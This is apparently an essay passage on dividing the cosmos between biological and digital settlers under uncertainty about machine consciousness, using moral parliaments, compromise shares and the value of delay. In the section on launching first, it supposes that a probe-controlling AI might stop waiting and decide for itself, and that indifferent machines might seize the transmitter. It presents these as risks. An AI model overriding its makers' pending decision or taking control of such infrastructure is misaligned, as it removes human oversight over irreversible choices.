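Most planners would give weight to more than two moral theories. Suppose a planner thinks digital minds are probably conscious and divides 100 seats among four parties. The total view gets 40 seats, and the other three get 20 each. The person-affecting party cares about people who are alive now, the suffering-focused party wants as little misery as possible, and the pro-biology party wants biological people among the stars even if digital minds are conscious.

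There are four plans. The package plan gives 99.9 percent of the stars to digital minds and 0.1 percent to biological people, reserves the Earth for those already living there, and imposes design rules that prevent 90 percent of the suffering expected in an all-digital galaxy. The scores are invented, and each party uses its own scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows each party's expected score from a lottery if every delegate voted for their favourite plan.

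| Plan | Total view (40 seats) | Person-affecting (20) | Suffering-focused (20) | Pro-biology (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All digital** | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **All biological** | Just above 0 | 50 | Just below 100 | 100 |
| **No settlement** | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| **Package** | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Expected from a lottery** | 59 | 58 | 58 | 38 |

Every party prefers the package to the lottery, so under Newberry and Ord's rule all the delegates would have reason to vote for it. Without negotiation, the all-digital plan would win with 40 votes. The design rules are the weakest part of the deal. If they prevented less than half of the expected suffering, the suffering-focused delegates would prefer the lottery, though the other 80 delegates could still pass the package.

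In the marketplace, the parties would start with 40 percent of the stars for digital minds, 20 percent for biological people and 20 percent left empty. The person-affecting party owns the remaining 20 percent but does not care what happens there. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man is fairly confident in a theory that lets him either buy his dream car or give the money to charity, but has some credence in another that requires him to give. They say he may spend the first theory's share either way. The planner could likewise give the person-affecting party's stars to anyone, so biological people could get anywhere from 20 to 40 percent before any trades. The suffering-focused party would have good reason to trade its empty stars for rules about how digital minds live everywhere else.

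Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets people run exercises like this. Users choose how many delegates represent each worldview, which includes moral theories, other values and attitudes to risk. The delegates then divide money among charitable projects. According to *Navigating donation dilemmas*, the tool calculates how much a worldview favours a project from how much of the project's effect promotes each value, how important that value is to the worldview, and how large the effect is overall. Users can also choose between several decision methods, including approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, and the Borda count, in which options earn points for their place in each delegate's ranking.

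The voting method could determine whether the settlers are biological or digital. Suppose the four parties cannot agree on a package and have to choose one of the other three plans. If the plan with the most first-choice votes wins, the all-digital plan is chosen. A Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last, with tied plans sharing their points. Under that method, the all-biological plan wins with 120 points to the all-digital plan's 110, because nobody ranks it last. These figures come from a made-up parliament, and changing a few seats would change the winner. Rethink Priorities gives a similar warning about its own examples, which depend on contentious assumptions about the probabilities of sentience and the size of each project's effects.

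Voting on two plans at a time can even produce a circle, in which each plan loses to another. Suppose three parties have equal numbers of seats. The first ranks digital minds first, biological people second and an empty galaxy last. The second ranks biological people first, an empty galaxy second and digital minds last. The third ranks an empty galaxy first, then digital minds, which it expects to be designed not to suffer, and then biological people, who would suffer. A majority then prefers digital minds to biological people, a majority prefers biological people to an empty galaxy, and a majority prefers an empty galaxy to digital minds. Newberry and Ord call such circles a major theoretical defect, but think they are almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism. Considering all three plans together would prevent this circle, but considering every choice together would be impossible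 in practice.

### Giving humans one part in ten thousand

A compromise works best when each side can have nearly everything it wants, and Shulman and Bostrom think this may be possible for humans and digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into welfare, or 99.99 percent to those digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

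They offer this partly to "hedge against moral error", and also to respect different moral views and avoid conflict. They assume that suitably designed digital minds would be conscious, so it is not a hedge against unconscious machines. The next table adds the view of someone who wants as many felt lives as possible and is certain, like Omar, that digital minds feel nothing. Each figure is a percentage of the best outcome on that view.

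| Policy | Total view, if digital minds are conscious | Ordinary human view | Total view, if digital minds feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything to humans** | Almost 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Everything to digital minds** | 100 | Possibly very low | 0 |
| **99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans** | 99.99 | Perhaps over 90 | 0.01 |

The compromise is good by both of Shulman and Bostrom's standards only because value by the human standard levels off quickly as resources increase. By the earlier formula, a delegate who is 90 percent satisfied with 0.01 percent of the resources would be half satisfied with about 0.001 percent. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of conscious lives, the same compromise loses 99.99 percent of the possible value. Omar's biology delegate would then refuse it in the marketplace, because the delegate already owns a fifth of the resources there.

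The deal also works only if each side can tolerate what the other does with its share. It would be a bad deal for someone who thought that digital minds were suffering on the other 99.99 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want the compromise to include measures against the mass production of terrible lives, even if they place some burden on humans. The compromise would also have to last even though digital minds would vastly outnumber the people it protected.

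Shulman and Bostrom think special protection for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, even though they accept that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They compare it to supporting minorities that are expensive to protect, and their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. A human reserve meant as a hedge against unconscious digital minds has a further defence against the charge of discrimination, because it protects against the possibility that digital minds do not have the same experience as humans.

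### Keeping the Milky Way

Bostrom had suggested a similar compromise in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Haggstrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might turn the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would be inclined to keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. He notes that the loss would be tiny "in fractional terms", because a hundred billion other galaxies would still produce pleasure.

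This one-galaxy reserve is much smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent. If probes could reach 4 billion galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for the fastest ones, 0.01 percent would be 400,000. A single galaxy could still hold about 2 × 10³⁰ biological people in habitats, which should satisfy anyone who mainly wants humanity to flourish. But someone who wanted as many conscious lives as possible would get only one part in 4 billion of what they could have had.

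Haggstrom objects to the appeal to fractions. He argues that the person who decides whether to keep the reserve affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so pleasure in other galaxies should be irrelevant. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive there and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. On the moral theory Bostrom assumes, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than anything people have done on Earth. Haggstrom compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the reserve, but argues that this preference is inconsistent with giving great weight to morality if morality requires choosing the larger number.

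Haggstrom is right that a total utilitarian has no reason to give up a galaxy just because many others remain. But giving up a small share can make sense when the alternative is a gamble. Suppose that without a deal, either humans or digital minds would end up with everything. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a total utilitarian should accept the compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 percent of resources if humans would otherwise have more than about a one in ten thousand chance of taking everything. Someone with the ordinary human view should accept it unless that chance is at least 90 percent. Both sides would therefore gain from the deal if the chance were between about 0.01 and 90 percent. But the programmer in Haggstrom's example already controls the outcome, so a total utilitarian in that position would gain nothing by giving up the Milky Way.

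## When the hedge must be bought and whether it would last

A moral parliament divides the stars according to what the planner believes at the time. A civilisation could instead postpone the division and try to find out whether digital minds are conscious. If it succeeded, it could send whichever settlers were better and would not need a hedge.

### What a year of delay costs

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing we send will ever reach the most distant galaxies, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. Relative to the galaxies, the limit moves inwards by about a light year every year, putting about three more out of reach. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year.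 Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but they lose about the same proportion to delay. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and a billion years about 20 percent.

Delay also wastes starlight. The Sun will shine steadily for about five billion more years, so each year of delay wastes about one five-billionth of its remaining light. Ord points out that starlight may be a minor resource, because stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass. At worst, for stars like the Sun, the wasted light would roughly double the loss from delay.

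The loss from waiting also depends on whether the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, since this kind of limit exists only if it does (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). According to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument suggest that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, is changing over time. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one of its models favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. If the acceleration faded without a collapse, we would lose fewer galaxies by waiting. If the universe were going to collapse, waiting would leave settlers less time before it did. The evidence is not yet strong enough to replace Ord's figure.

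In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for 10²⁹ digital lives, or more than 10¹³ biological ones. But he concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of our potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At Ord's rate, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1 percent of the reachable universe.

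Even a small danger from waiting would count against it. A 5,000-year delay puts about a millionth of the galaxies out of reach, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that prevented settlement would be an equal expected loss. Ord notes that a civilisation with many independent settlements is harder to destroy. But JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that as independent actors multiply, one of them will almost inevitably start something that could destroy a whole galaxy, such as runaway self-replicating machines, unless a very effective government prevents it. Whether waiting makes the civilisation safer therefore matters much more than how many galaxies the delay puts out of reach.

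Bostrom adds that people who care mainly about those now alive should put more weight on speed, so that today's people live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. This is a stronger reason to hurry with medicine than with starships, since the solar system has plenty of room for everyone now alive.

### What the answer would be worth

Suppose research would reveal for certain whether digital minds are conscious. If every life adds the same amount of value, calculating the value of the answer takes three steps. One unit is again the value of all the biological people that the settled resources could support.

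1. Without the answer, the planner sends only digital minds, provided *p* is above 1/*R*. The expected value is *pR*.
2. With the answer, the planner sends digital minds if they are conscious, which is worth *R*, and biological people if they are not, which is worth 1. Before the research begins, the expected value is *pR* + (1 − *p*).
3. The answer therefore adds 1 − *p* units. As a fraction of the original expected value, that is (1 − *p*)/(*pR*).

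When *p* is 0.5, the fraction is 1/*R*. If *R* is a million, the answer is worth a millionth of the expected value, which justifies waiting about 5,000 years. If *R* is 10¹⁵, the answer justifies a wait of less than three minutes.

Partial evidence would help this planner even less. Evidence that lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.01 would not change the plan, because digital minds would still have far more expected value. When *R* is a million, evidence matters only if it could lower *p* below one in a million, and philosophical arguments rarely produce that much certainty.

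The result is very different if every doubling of the conscious population adds the same value. When *p* is 0.5, the planner's best hedge gives half the stars to each kind of settler. Whatever the truth is, about half of the resources are then wasted. Knowing the truth would double the conscious population, so the planner should be willing to lose half of the reachable galaxies to learn it. In general, the answer is worth as much as multiplying the population by e^*H*, where

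*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

For Ruth, whose *p* is 0.8, *H* is 0.5. Learning the answer would be as good as having 1.65 times as many people, so she should accept losing up to 39 percent of the galaxies to learn it. *R* does not appear in the formula. Research that gave only partial evidence, moving *p* from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, would justify losing about 30 percent of the galaxies.

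On another kind of view, an unconscious galaxy wastes a fixed share of all attainable value. The best possible settlement counts as 1, whether it consists of 10³⁶ digital minds or far fewer biological people. Omar reaches this view by giving his two moral theories equal stakes. At a *p* of 0.8, sending only digital minds is worth 0.8 and knowing the truth is worth 1, so learning it justifies losing up to 20 percent of the galaxies. It is harder to see why Ruth would hold such a view, since she would have to care about the proportion of possible lives that exist rather than their number.

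The table shows the longest delay that a certain answer would justify. The figures in billions of years are approximate and assume Ord's model of the expansion is right.

| How value works | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Every life adds the same amount, and *R* is 10⁶** | 5,000 years | 1,250 years |
| **Every life adds the same amount, and *R* is 10¹⁵** | Under 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
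| **Every doubling adds the same amount** | 4 billion years | Nearly 3 billion years |
| **An unconscious galaxy wastes a fixed share** | 4 billion years | About a billion years |

The planners with the most reason to wait are mostly those who would otherwise hedge heavily. Someone who would send only digital minds anyway gains very little from learning more.

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* quotes a suggestion that spreading to the stars might be irreversible. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years and calls the idea spectacularly bad. For a total utilitarian with *p* at 0.5 and *R* at a million, a million years would be 200 times too long if consciousness were the only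 question. But other questions might justify a longer wait. *For A Deep Reflection* says that past societies would of course have done terrible things if they had settled space without such a period.

### Whether anyone could find the answer

Asking digital minds whether they are conscious would probably not settle the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) describes opposing commercial pressures. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will probably build AIs that act as if they do. Developers will also have reasons to train AIs to deny being sentient, because sentience would complicate their business. An AI's testimony may therefore reflect only its training. A description of something like experience would be better evidence if it came from an AI that had never encountered human talk about experience.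 Even then, a follower of Searle could say the program produced the description without feeling anything.

Experiments on people can show which brain processes accompany experience, because people can report what they see and feel. This method cannot show whether a chip preserves experience when it replaces a neuron. If the chip does the neuron's job perfectly, the patient will say the same things whether or not any experience has faded, as Chalmers's Joe does.

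A failure to emulate the brain could be more informative than a success. If engineers reproduced everything they thought neurons computed and the emulations still did not behave like people, the brain would probably be doing something that the programs left out. If no program could do it, that would count heavily against digital settlers. A successful emulation would rule out theories on which software cannot even behave like a brain, but biological naturalists could still say that it felt nothing.

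Brain research could show which kinds of organisation matter for consciousness. This seems more likely to improve estimates of *c*, the probability that a particular design is conscious if software can be, than of *q*, the probability that software can be conscious at all. But a civilisation that found a design with a low *c* could build a better one, so biological settlers are mainly insurance against a low *q*. Waiting is less likely to resolve doubt about *q*.

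*For A Deep Reflection* recommends planning with the help of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), partly to avoid serious moral errors. Such an AI might find a decisive argument about substrate independence that no human has thought of. People could examine the argument without trusting what the AI said about its own feelings, though they might not be able to follow it.

If McClelland is right that we will probably remain unable to tell whether digital minds are conscious, the chance of getting an answer by waiting is small. A 1 percent chance of a conclusive answer would reduce the total utilitarian's wait from 5,000 years to 50. A planner with the same *p* of 0.5 who values every doubling equally could still justify waiting about 35 million years.

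### Launching first and deciding later

A civilisation could send out probes before it knows whether digital minds are conscious. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes small spacecraft that carry an AI and general-purpose robots. On arrival they would build an industrial base, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If these probes also carried human genomes and the tools for growing people, they could prepare each site and then wait for instructions on which kind of society to build.

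The instructions could overtake most of the probes. Suppose the probes travel at half the speed of light and the civilisation finds its answer 5,000 years after launch. A radio message would reach any star more than 5,000 light years away before the probe did. Perhaps a billion closer stars, out of at least 10²⁰ in reach, would go unused while their probes waited for the message. The loss is so small that even a total utilitarian with *p* at 0.5 and *R* at 10¹⁵ could accept the wait.

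Probes travelling at half the speed of light can reach only half as far as light can, and at Ord's rate, signals from Earth will be able to cover that distance for more than 10 billion years. If the probes travelled at 99 percent of the speed of light, new instructions could reach the most distant ones only if sent within about 165 million years.

The weak point is the AI that has to wait. *Until the stars burn out* argues that an AI that maintains a state of affairs only as a means to its other goals should become more willing to end it as it gets smarter. An AI that was waiting only because its makers thought it wise might eventually decide the matter for itself. Whoever controlled the transmitter would also have enormous power, since a single message could determine what happened in millions of galaxies.

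Keeping the choice open is useful only if the people or machines who make it care about the right things. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that leaving the decision about colonising space to better-informed agents creates option value, but warns that indifferent or malicious agents might end up in control. If unconscious machines that did not care about experience took over the transmitter, they would have no reason to ask for biological settlers.

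The table compares this plan with other ways of keeping the choice open.

| Plan | What it preserves | What could end the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay all launches** | The whole choice, less one part in 5 billion of the galaxies each year | An unauthorised launch, or a catastrophe at home |
| **Send probes that can build either society** | Nearly the whole choice | An AI that stops waiting, or a false message |
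| **Send stored genomes with digital settlers** | The means of creating biological people | Digital settlers who leave no room or discard the genomes |
| **Leave some star systems empty** | The choice for those systems | Anyone moving in |
| **Keep only the Earth biological** | Life on Earth | Digital settlement of everything else |

Stored genomes would add almost nothing to the payload, but sending them would not give future biological settlers a right to any territory. If digital settlers had already filled a star system, somebody would have to persuade or force them to give it up for people who did not yet exist.

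Empty star systems would provide that territory with little waste. Leaving 0.01 percent of the stars unused for 5,000 years would waste about one ten-billionth of the starlight available over five billion years, whereas giving them to biological people permanently would reduce the digital minds' capacity by one ten-thousandth. But if digital minds turned out not to be conscious, only the 0.01 percent would still be available. Baum and Owe suggest similar reserves, which they call exopreserves, to protect alien life or anything else of value already there.

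Their main proposal, to preserve the Earth and its surroundings and reshape the rest, leaves far fewer options open. They recommend it partly as a hedge against mistakes. For example, if an AI misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and filled the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces, the Earth would still be valuable. They acknowledge that the boundary might also fail, and the Earth could then be lost too. Even if it held, biological people could not expand beyond it, so it would be too late to help if we learned that digital minds felt nothing.

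Baum and Owe also describe a more flexible version, in which settlers who discovered a better way to use the cosmos could leave the regions already settled as they were and apply the new method further out. A civilisation that began with digital settlers could switch to biological ones in the same way, provided the settlers at the frontier agreed. After 5,000 years it would have settled only stars within 5,000 light years, so nearly all of the cosmos would still be available.

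They might not agree, and perhaps nobody could make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a cloud of dust would destroy ships arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, the first allocation of the stars could last indefinitely, whether it came from a treaty, an auction or a race. They also calculate that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Anyone who launched later would have almost no chance of catching the probes.

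The rules for the hedge therefore have to be in place before anyone can launch such probes, even if the settlers leave much later. An agreement to delay would also have to bind everyone able to launch. An authority that enforced it for thousands of years would need great power, which it might use to impose its own answer.

### Keeping the reserve biological

If each reserved star has the same chance of being lost every year and nobody ever recovers a lost one, that chance must be no more than about 7 in 10 million for half the stars to remain after a million years. For half to remain after a billion years, it must be no more than about 7 in 10 billion. No human institution has a record that comes close to supporting such estimates.

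The most obvious threat is the digital majority. In the ten-million-star example, there could be 10¹⁹ digital minds for every biological person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would then give digital minds political control, including control over property rights. They discuss requiring anyone who creates copies of themselves to share their voting power with the copies, and argue that we would want a rule like this for humans too if humans could copy themselves. The rule would stop people from winning elections by mass-producing voters, but it would not prevent a military takeover.

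Biological settlers would be safer if they controlled whole star systems and their own defences than if they shared each star with much more powerful digital neighbours, though sharing would use far fewer resources.

A reserve that covered a whole group of galaxies would be safer still in the very long run. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut each group off from all the others, so no attack or disaster could spread between them. The Milky Way alone would be a poor choice, because gravity binds it to Andromeda and the two will merge. The reserve would need to cover the entire Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include both, and survive until the group was cut off.

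Biological settlers might also give up the reserve voluntarily. If uploading offered a longer and more comfortable life, settlers at one star after another could choose to upload until no biological people were left. A ban on uploading would prevent this, but if uploads are conscious, people would die needlessly under it. A better rule might let anyone upload as long as they then left the reserve. Uploads could travel out as signals, and if too many people left, machines could raise new settlers from stored genomes.

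Such a rule would still need a definition of a biological person. Settlers might replace their neurons with chips a few at a time, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, to treat illness or improve their memories. The law would have to set how many chips someone could have and still count as biological, although nobody would know whether the number affected consciousness.

AI could make the rules last. MacAskill suggests that a government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of the AI in many places. Officials could later consult the original AI to check that its successors had not diverged from it. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in a similar way. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements might continue even after everyone involved regretted them.

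The danger of a permanent reserve is that it would go on displacing *R* digital lives for every biological one even if somebody proved that digital minds were conscious. The agreement could release the stars once there was proof, but somebody would have to judge the proof, and digital minds would gain if it were accepted while biological settlers would gain if it were rejected. Wrongly releasing the reserve could destroy everything the hedge was meant to protect. Wrongly keeping it would deprive digital minds of 0.01 percent of their capacity if the reserve were that small, or a fifth under Omar's 20 percent hedge.

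Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the founders design a large majority of digital minds to have very good lives and to want to uphold the arrangement's rules, including when those minds design their successors. The reserve would then have powerful defenders who did not see defending it as a burden.

It may be wrong to create minds that are certain to consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would react to a proposal to genetically engineer human eggs and sperm to give the children particular dispositions. Many people would object to such detailed control over another person's character, even if the children were happy. MacAskill describes a dictator using the same technique to design citizens who would never rebel, so the dictator would not need to watch them.

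Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, human parents can leave their children's genes unaltered, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so it seems reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered human might have deeper desires that conflicted with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could be free of such conflict, especially if the added preference were mild and hardly affected the rest of its life.

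The reply about programmers shows that somebody has to choose, but it doesn't justify choosing preferences that benefit the designer. The absence of inner conflict is only partly reassuring, because a mind designed never to object cannot tell us whether it has been wronged. The objection is weaker when the demand is small, and wanting to leave one star in ten thousand alone is very different from wanting to serve a master. On the view that only conscious beings matter, engineering consent would wrong nobody in the case the reserve is meant for, where digital minds feel nothing.
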